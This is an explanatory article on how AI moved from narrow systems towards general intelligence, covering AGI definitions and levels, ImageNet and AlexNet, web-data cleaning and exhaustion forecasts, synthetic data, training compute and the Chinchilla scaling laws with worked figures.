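# From Narrow AI to Artificial General Intelligence: What Drives the Transition and How Close It Is

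## What separates narrow AI from general AI?

Narrow AI, or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), is AI built or trained for one kind of task. Chess engines, spam filters and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all narrow, however well they work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as writing, calculating, planning, diagnosing an illness or learning an unfamiliar job. Definitions of AGI differ on how many tasks a system must perform, how well it must perform them, and whether physical work such as cooking counts. Some researchers think AGI already exists and others think it is far off, partly because they define it differently.

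"Narrow" refers to the range of tasks an AI can do, not how well it does them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess better than almost anyone alive but could do nothing else.

### Where the terms come from

The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 already had human-level machines in mind. The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" came about forty years later, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future weapons by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared an arms race between states whose factories and armies could run without people. By AGI he meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They did not have to be conscious, but they had to be able to reason with general knowledge and replace a person in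 almost any industrial or military role, from running a mine to planning a battle.

AI researchers came up with the term independently. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and disliked their working title, "Real AI". When he asked friends for alternatives, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), a small group adopted the term after staying committed to the field's original goal through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the prestige of AI research was low.

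Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, credit the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil with introducing the opposite term, "narrow AI", in 2005. In a Forbes essay that August, quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), Kurzweil defined it as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples included programs that route e-mail, diagnose heart disease and land aircraft. He contrasted these with "strong" AI, which would have the full range of human intelligence, and forecast that the necessary hardware would exist by 2020 (Kurzweil Library, *Long Live AI*, 2005). The term "narrow AI" may have spread in 2005 rather than originated then, since Goertzel remembers Kurzweil already pairing "strong" with "narrow" when the book needed a title.

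Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the term "strong AI" for two reasons. It implies that systems like Deep Blue are "weak AI", which is an odd description, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Goertzel concedes that "general" has a drawback too, since no real intelligence is good at everything and generality therefore has to come in degrees.

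### Breadth and level of performance

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to separate how many things a system can do from how well it does them. It defines *performance* as how a system compares with people on a given task, and *generality* as the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard. The paper sets these out in a grid, with levels of performance as rows and narrow and general systems as the two columns. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help.

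The examples below are the ones that Morris and colleagues chose, and they reflect the systems of 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator, compiler | people working through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
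| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaFold | none (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

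The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill. To count as competent at written English, for example, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues place pocket calculators at Level 0 because they do not count them as AI. Musser describes calculators as superhuman but narrow, which is a fair account of their arithmetic, but he and Morris's group differ on what to call AI. Stockfish belongs in the bottom row of the narrow column because no human player can beat it. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, belongs there too because it performs that single task better than the world's leading scientists.

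Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, are harder to place because their abilities are uneven. A system's rating is the minimum level it achieves on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading models competent at short essays and simple coding, but only emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things. They therefore placed the models at Level 1 in the general column, with a second entry at Level 2 in the narrow column for the few tasks the models did well. Those ratings are out of date for the models of late 2026. Current models still belong in the general column, since their range is at least as wide, but their level is disputed.

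To compare AI systems, researchers would need an agreed benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A chess engine is simple to test because its only job is to play chess, so researchers can score it by its wins and losses. For a general system, somebody has to decide which tasks represent all the others. Morris and colleagues described what such a benchmark should contain but did not build one. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported in March 2026 that existing tests still left large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition.

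The two columns are the crudest part of the scheme. AlphaFold does one thing and Siri answers many kinds of request, yet both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose graded levels of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports their complaint that the original grid makes generality a yes-or-no property. With only two columns, a system that gradually takes on more tasks appears unchanged until it is reclassified as general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a separate objection, that a laboratory wrote the grid and no established procedure governs changes to its levels or tests. This matters when the same laboratory builds systems that the grid would rate.

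### A continuum or a line

Whether narrow AI becomes AGI at a specific moment depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues wanted to divide the path to AGI into stages, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. On that view, a system can move towards AGI by doing more tasks or by doing the same tasks better, so AGI may arrive gradually rather than on a particular date.

Other definitions set a single condition, and some are much more demanding than others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, because they could do a wide range of things nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues match that standard to the Emerging level. They match Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, to Competent. They place the definition in OpenAI's 2018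 charter, highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", at Exceptional. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a still more demanding definition from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, for whom AGI must exceed the smartest humans at *all* cognitive skills, which roughly matches the bottom row of the grid.

So the same system may be AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard and fall three levels short of OpenAI's, even when everyone agrees on what it can do. The definitions also differ in what they require. OpenAI's refers to economic value, so it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. One of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's tests is cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot body. Morris and colleagues say physical ability adds to generality but isn't required for it. They also ask only that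 a system be able to do the work, not that anyone has put it to use.

In practice, the two ways of thinking differ over systems with uneven abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system with a sample of adults on each. Suppose a system beats most of the sample on nine faculties but falls well below the median on the tenth. On a continuum, this is simply the system's profile, but the system fails to meet a definition that requires every human cognitive skill. That failure may be serious, because Burnell and colleagues expect a marked weakness in any one faculty to leave a system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do.

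Each level of the grid still has a threshold, and Morris and colleagues think the one for Competent AGI best fits many older definitions of AGI. They don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass to earn a rating. They suggest it would be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Any exact figure would be a convention. Goertzel made a similar point about the standard itself when he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

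### How the scope of AI widened

For most of the field's history, no AI was general. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) explains how that changed by dividing the history into four periods according to where a system's knowledge came from, with medical diagnosis as an example in each.

From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, the knowledge came from experts, who dictated rules of the form "if the patient has this symptom, suspect that disease" for a program to apply. Mycin, which diagnosed blood diseases, was an early success. But getting the rules from experts could take years, and the larger systems broke easily and made common-sense errors that no expert had thought to prevent.

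In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers turned to *machine learning*, in which a program works out the relationships from examples. To predict pneumonia, they would gather the records of patients with and without it and let the program search for the pattern that best separated the two groups. A *loss function*, a formula that measures the program's errors, guided the search. Adjusting a model to reduce its errors is called *training*. Preparing the data still took a lot of work. A person had to describe each scan in terms the program could use, such as "inflammation", and label each case with the right answer.

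Deep learning removed much of that preparation. It uses a *neural network*, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in an X-ray. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers of its own, adds up the results, applies a simple further step and passes the output to the next layer, until the last one produces an answer. The network's own numbers are its *parameters*, or weights, and large models have billions of them. They start out close to random, and so do the answers. After each batch of examples, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over many rounds, the early layers of a vision network come to respond to lines and colours and the later ones to windows or doors, although nobody has specified these features.

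Learning does not separate narrow AI from AGI, because a deep network can learn and still be narrow. In a table contrasting the two, Jiang and colleagues describe narrow AI as running on fixed programming and AGI as learning from its surroundings. But AlphaGo and AlphaFold are narrow systems that learned their abilities. Dhar's pneumonia model also learned, yet it might fail at a nearby hospital because it was trained only on patients from its own.

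In Dhar's fourth period, models train on almost every kind of material, for a task that isn't specific to any one job. A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next token. (Images and sound can be cut into tokens as well.) To predict well across medical textbooks, court judgments and jokes, the model has to learn something about medicine, law and humour. It can then answer questions about pneumonia even though no one built a model for pneumonia. Dhar summarizes the four periods as learning from humans, from curated data, from any kind of data, and finally from all kinds of data in a way that carries over to new situations. His name for the last period, "General Intelligence", refers to the approach. He did not claim that the ChatGPT of 2023 matched people, and said that it lacked their common sense.

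Dhar's periods mark when each method became dominant, which could be long after it was first developed. Frank Rosenblatt described a simple neural network in 1958, and Arthur Samuel published his work on a draughts program that learned in 1959, years before the expert systems that begin Dhar's scheme. The usual explanation for the delay is that these early ideas needed more data and computing power than were available at the time. Dhar expected further growth in both, and in the variety of data, to bring further progress. Jiang and colleagues emphasize perception and action, and consider interaction with the physical world essential for closing the gap between narrow AI and AGI.

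Together, these views claim that a combination of better sensors, more data, faster processing and better learning methods turns narrow AI into AGI. This is wrong for any individual system. Between Deep Blue and Stockfish, chess engines gained faster hardware and better methods, and they moved from Level 4 to Level 5 on the grid but stayed in the narrow column. Similarly, more protein data would make AlphaFold a better predictor of proteins. The claim is plausible only for the field as a whole, where the four improvements allowed researchers to build a different kind of system. Even there, it needs evidence that the improvements widened what AI can do and separate evidence that more of them will be enough to reach AGI. Dhar himself doubted the second point, writing that several basic aspects of intelligence remained mysterious and that larger versions of the existing models were unlikely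 to explain them.

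## How did sensors and the internet supply the data?

Sensors supplied much of the data behind image and speech recognition, but the first AI systems with broad abilities learned mostly from text people had written and put online. A sensor turns physical signals such as light, heat or pressure into numbers. Before a program can learn from those numbers, people or software have to store them, pick out the useful ones and, for many tasks, attach the right answers.

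### From light to a training example

When someone photographs a dog with a phone, the lens focuses light onto a chip with millions of tiny detectors. Light knocks electrons loose in each detector, and brighter light frees more of them. A circuit then measures the resulting charge in each detector and rounds it to a whole number, often one of 1,024 levels, in a step called *digitisation*. Each detector sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the phone's software estimates the other two from neighbouring detectors. Each dot of the finished picture, or *pixel*, then consists of three numbers.

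A frame of ordinary high-definition video has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. At three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, a camera produces 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 = 186,624,000 bytes a second, or about 670 gigabytes an hour. Phones therefore compress video to roughly a hundredth of that size, mainly by storing only what changes between frames and dropping detail viewers would hardly notice.

To turn stored files into training examples for a program that recognises dogs, someone has to find the dog pictures among millions of others, discard any that are blurred or irrelevant, and label the rest "dog". Labelling a picture often costs more than taking it.

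*Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) names falling manufacturing costs as a main reason why sensors spread. Cheap image sensors gave researchers the photographs from which programs learned to recognise objects. Digital microphones, which measure air pressure thousands of times a second, supplied recordings that people matched with transcripts so that programs could learn to recognise speech. Motion sensors in phones and watches record acceleration and rotation, which lets a program count steps or tell walking from cycling. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which takes 200 billionths of a second from a wall 30 metres away. Many such measurements give a self-driving car a three-dimensional map of its surroundings.

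### ImageNet and AlexNet

The best-known dataset that cheap cameras made possible is ImageNet, whose makers wanted pictures of most of the things that English has nouns for. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and by August 2014 they had 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

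The ImageNet team found photographs by typing the name of each category into several image search engines. They also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Many of the results were wrong. To filter them out, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the object. Harder categories needed more votes. For example, confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five votes, more than confirming that it showed a cat. When a separate group checked a sample of categories, 99.7% of the images were correct.

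The checking mattered as much as the number of images. An earlier collection, TinyImages, had 80 million pictures, more than five times as many as ImageNet, but they were only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had verified them. Russakovsky and colleagues considered the collection less suitable for testing because it had many errors.

From 2010 the team ran a yearly competition on part of ImageNet. In 2012 entrants received 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog. Their programs then had to label 100,000 new images. Because a photograph could contain several objects but had only one official label, each program got five guesses per image. The *top-5 error rate* is the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

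Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a deep neural network that became known as AlexNet. It had about 60 million parameters and was *convolutional*, meaning it slid small filters, each with its own parameters, across the image. Because each filter covers the whole image, a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. Four more convolutional layers combined the filters' outputs into larger patterns, and three final layers turned those patterns into a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

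AlexNet's top-5 error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. On the 2010 test images, its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best previously published method, which relied on hand-designed features.

Every team in 2012 had access to the same training images, so AlexNet's lead came from its learning method and the graphics chips that ran it. The dataset was still necessary, because a network with 60 million parameters could have memorised a small collection. The main competition before ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, had about 20,000 images in 20 categories.

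AlexNet also needed only a small fraction of the data a camera records. It processed each picture at 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, whereas a 12-megapixel phone photograph contains 36 million.

AlexNet was successful, but it was a narrow system. Its training images showed a great variety of things, but it had learned only to choose labels for them from a fixed list. It could not count the dogs in a picture, read a sign or answer a question. To add a category, somebody had to collect and label new photographs and train the network again.

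### Text from the web

Language models can learn from text without anyone paying to label it. They train by predicting the next token, and the text itself contains the right answer, so any readable page can serve as training material. Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages that software collects automatically. People typed most of this text. Some of it reports what sensors measured, as weather records do, but sensors supplied little of the data directly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could attempt many kinds of task, trained on 300 billion tokens from books, web pages and code.

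Crawled pages need a lot of cleaning. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and is 10 to 20 times larger with its layout code. After extracting the text, developers still have to remove advertising, gibberish and lists of links.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a small Chinese and English model filtered its training data. They removed most bad text with simple rules. For cases the rules could not handle, they trained *classifiers*, programs that sort good text from bad, on labels from a larger language model. They used classifiers sparingly because a classifier's biases can affect all of the new model's training data.

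Developers also remove copies, since the same article or licence may appear on thousands of sites. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so many use a shortcut called *MinHash*:

- The program cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words and uses a formula to turn each run into a scrambled number.
- It keeps only the smallest number, then repeats the process with other formulas. With 100 formulas, a document of any length shrinks to 100 numbers.
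- For each formula, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are their sets of runs. This is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.

If that fraction is 80%, the two documents will match on about 80 of their 100 numbers, and the program can delete one of the documents.

MinHash misses a short passage that recurs in otherwise different pages, such as a cookie notice. To find these, the Index developers used a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts identical passages of any length next to each other. Even aggressive cleaning leaves some repetition behind, including near-copies and reworded templates, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware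 Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests ways to remove repeated passages from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection that still has 6.28 trillion tokens.

Cleaning removes most web text. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. They cite a 2023 experiment in which a model did best when trained on about a tenth of the original crawl. Adding the rest seemed no better than repeating the best tenth.

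Datasets are enormous even after cleaning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as GPT-3 had. They come from web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that built the model, says its sources are public information from the internet and licensed data.

Datasets of text and pictures have no common unit (Our World in Data, 2026), but they can be roughly compared by storage size. At about four bytes per token, the training text for DeepSeek-V4 would take up 128 terabytes. The phone camera described above would produce that much uncompressed video in eight days.

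### The claim that connected devices lead to AGI

Those eight days of video match DeepSeek's whole collection in volume but are not as valuable, so volume is not what matters. The claim that connected devices will lead to AGI rests on a similar assumption about volume. The claim was already circulating in business writing by the late 2010s, when companies were promoting the *Internet of Things* (IoT), the network of machines and household objects that send sensor readings over the internet.

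Soni, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Businesses*, called data the "fuel" of AI. They argued that a shortage of it had held the field back until cheap, low-power sensors appeared, and they credited the rise of deep learning to big data and specialised chips. ("Big" has no fixed meaning here. Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, define it relative to the processing power available.)

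AI Time Journal's *Anticipating AI, Data Analytics, and IoT Convergence as Artificial Intelligence Evolves* (2019) explicitly linked data from connected devices to AGI. The article promoted a market-research firm's reports and forecast an AGI market of more than $50 billion by 2023. Much of it argued that companies would need AGI because devices were producing more data than existing tools could interpret, but that need does not explain how anyone would build AGI.

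Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a more careful version in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, proposing to train language models on data from phones and other devices as public text runs out. They cite a projection that IoT devices would generate 79.4 zettabytes in 2025 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). For smartphones, they estimate 33.1 million terabytes over five years, assuming one gigabyte per device, which is roughly 260,000 times as much as DeepSeek-V4's text. They also value this data because it is recent and varied, but concede that much of it may be noisy, unclean or harmful and would need filtering.

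Without cameras and microphones, nobody could have trained programs to recognise faces or speech, and robots need data about movement that text cannot provide. But a large volume of sensor readings may contain little to learn from. A thermometer that takes a reading every second produces 86,400 a day, most of them nearly identical to the one before. A model could learn to predict these readings almost perfectly without learning why a heating system fails, which a short repair manual might explain. Text is unusually useful because its writers have already worked out what matters and often say why.

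More connected devices don't necessarily mean more training data. Stewart and colleagues cite a count of 14.3 billion connected devices in 2022 and a forecast of 29 billion by 2027. They also describe a newer kind of sensor that interprets its readings itself and sends out only the result, such as whether a person is standing in front of it. This protects privacy and saves bandwidth, but it also keeps the raw readings out of datasets.

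### How much human text is left

Text is useful, but its supply is limited. Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch, estimated that supply by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page. With 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and four bytes per token, this gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

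Villalobos and colleagues then lowered the total to account for low-quality text and raised it because developers can train on good text several times. They put this "effective stock" at around 300 trillion tokens in their 2024 summary, but a chart in the paper shows about 400 trillion.

The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028. The full projection, which also accounts for limits on computing power, gives 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock of text, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers train small models on more text than is efficient for their size because small models are cheap to run, and this could bring the date forward by about a year.

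This forecast has changed before. The first version, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026, but developers then found ways to get more out of the data they had (Fortune, 2024). The growth rate may not hold either. It implies datasets of nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek-V4's dataset is little more than half that size, although some laboratories do not publish their figures.

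By mid-2026 researchers disagreed about whether the data shortage had arrived. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* states that frontier developers have exhausted high-quality public text and must now reuse it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), from the same month, puts exhaustion a few years away. Both cite earlier work for these claims, and the answer depends on how strictly one defines "high-quality". The trend is clearer, since *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

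Reusing text helps up to a point. In a 2023 study that Villalobos and colleagues cite, repeating data or adding more code made up for losing up to 75% of the text. With too many repeats, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text, a problem called *overfitting*.

Other sources of data would delay the shortage less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and all the video to 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens of text, but using them would be a grave breach of privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. This also weakens the case for using phone data, at least when it is text. Paying people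 to write is hardly practical, because ten million full-time typists would produce only 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What synthetic data can replace

*Synthetic data* is training material that a program generates. It works best where software can check the answers. The game program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. The check matters because it adds information the model did not already have. There is no equally reliable test for the quality of a history essay.

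Developers also use models to rework human material. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 10.6 trillion tokens that adds summaries, tests and translations between programming languages to real code. Mellum2's developers found these additions useful as a complement to the original code, especially for smaller models. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) goes further by training models to rewrite human documents faithfully in forms that another model can learn more from.

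The main worry about synthetic data is *model collapse*. In experiments published in 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the output became steadily more uniform and less realistic. Rare material disappears first because a model's output can omit it by chance. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of human text, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes a million words. The chance that the word never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If it is missing, the next model has no example to learn from, and neither do the models after it. Unusual facts, minority dialects and uncommon opinions can vanish in the same way.

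Critics replied that developers would not normally throw away their human text. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added synthetic data in each round, and the models did not collapse. Villalobos and colleagues list several other studies in which mixing human and synthetic data, or making the synthetic data more varied, reduced the problem. So the 2023 result applies mainly to models trained almost entirely on other models' output.

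Human-written text is getting harder to separate from AI-generated text because AI-generated text also ends up on the web. In 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues compare that yearly figure with the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

They still regard synthetic data as one of the most promising ways around the shortage. But a model that rewrites medical papers cannot supply the result of a trial that nobody has run. They expect that AI systems will probably have to make their own observations and run their own experiments to learn things people don't already know.

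## How much did computing power contribute?

By central estimates, about half of the recent improvement in language models comes from extra computing power and the rest from better methods and data. The split is rough, partly because some of the most important new methods are fully effective only in very large training runs. Similarly, trillions of tokens of text would have been of little use to AI researchers in 2010, because no machine they could afford could have processed them all.

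### Chips and clusters

Running a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that each token passes through GPT-3 as a list of 12,288 numbers. A single step may multiply that list by a table of 12,288 × 12,288 parameters. This takes about 151 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another.

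A computer's main processor has a few powerful cores, each designed to run varied instructions quickly. A *graphics processing unit* (GPU) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers at the same time. Manufacturers designed GPUs to calculate the colours of millions of pixels in video games, which, like training a neural network, takes huge numbers of identical, independent calculations. The Toronto team trained AlexNet in about six days on two graphics cards sold to gamers.

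Later chips dropped most of the graphics hardware and kept the arithmetic units. Google's *tensor processing unit* (TPU) arranges thousands of multipliers in a grid, and each one passes its result directly to its neighbour. This reduces the need to fetch numbers from memory, which is often slower than multiplying them.

Chips also became faster by using less exact numbers. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model called Chinchilla on TPUs, with most of the arithmetic in *bfloat16*. This format stores a number in 16 binary digits, or bits, instead of 32. It covers the same range, but with only two or three significant figures. The team also kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because training changes them by tiny amounts. In bfloat16 the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 and the update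 is lost. Newer chips can calculate in eight or even four bits, and each halving roughly doubles their top speed.

No single chip can train a large model. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore spread the model and its training text over many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Moving 350 gigabytes takes less than a second over the links between H100s in the same machine, but almost five minutes over a 10-gigabit office network, and links that slow would leave most of a cluster idle most of the time.

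### Counting the operations

*Training compute* is the number of additions and multiplications in a training run, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). A short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N.

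GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of the chips' top speed. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take about 25 years on one H100, or about nine days on a thousand.

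The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with the others in the passage. It gives 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted 5.8 × 10^23. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number of parameters used per token.

### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 1.97, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

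Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. When data was plentiful, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Doubling the data in a large enough model multiplied it by about 0.94, and doubling the compute, if allocated optimally, by about 0.97. At that last rate, cutting the loss by a tenth takes about eight times the compute. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent. Formulas fitted to such curves are called *scaling laws*. They let developers use cheap small models to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

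Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years, training GPT-3, Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on around 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They gave two main reasons why Kaplan's earlier result was different. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to reveal a slight bend in the curve. Kaplan's team had also used the same *learning-rate schedule* for every run. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and a run gives the best results if the rate shrinks towards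 the end. Measurements taken partway through a long run, before the rate had fully shrunk, therefore made training on less text look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues say this contributed to the advice to increase size faster than data.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size (70 billion parameters), on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The result led to a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

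### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word of a text isn't fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results, and α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

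The constants first published were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the equation to 240 of the original data points, recovered from the position and colour of each dot in a chart. This changed E from 1.69 to 1.8172, A from 406.4 to 482.01, α from 0.34 to 0.3478, B from 410.7 to 2085.43 and β from 0.28 to 0.3658. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had caused part of the error. The DeepMind team later confirmed that the program that fitted the curve had also stopped too early. At Chinchilla's scale, the old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's advice, while the corrected ones give about 20.

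With the corrected constants, the equation gives these losses for Chinchilla and for three larger models, each with twice the parameters and twice the text of the one before:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 | |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.940 | 0.034 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.913 | 0.027 |
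| 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.892 | 0.021 |

Each row uses four times as much compute as the row above, and each improvement is about 78% as large as the one before. From the top row to the bottom, using 64 times as much compute raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.9% to 15.1%.

The equation also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Limited data added 0.132 to its loss, while limited size added only 0.050. For Chinchilla, the two amounts are nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.081, and the total is lower. A shortage of text would unbalance them again. With the data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even a model with unlimited parameters would still have a loss of 1.892, the same as in the last row of the table.

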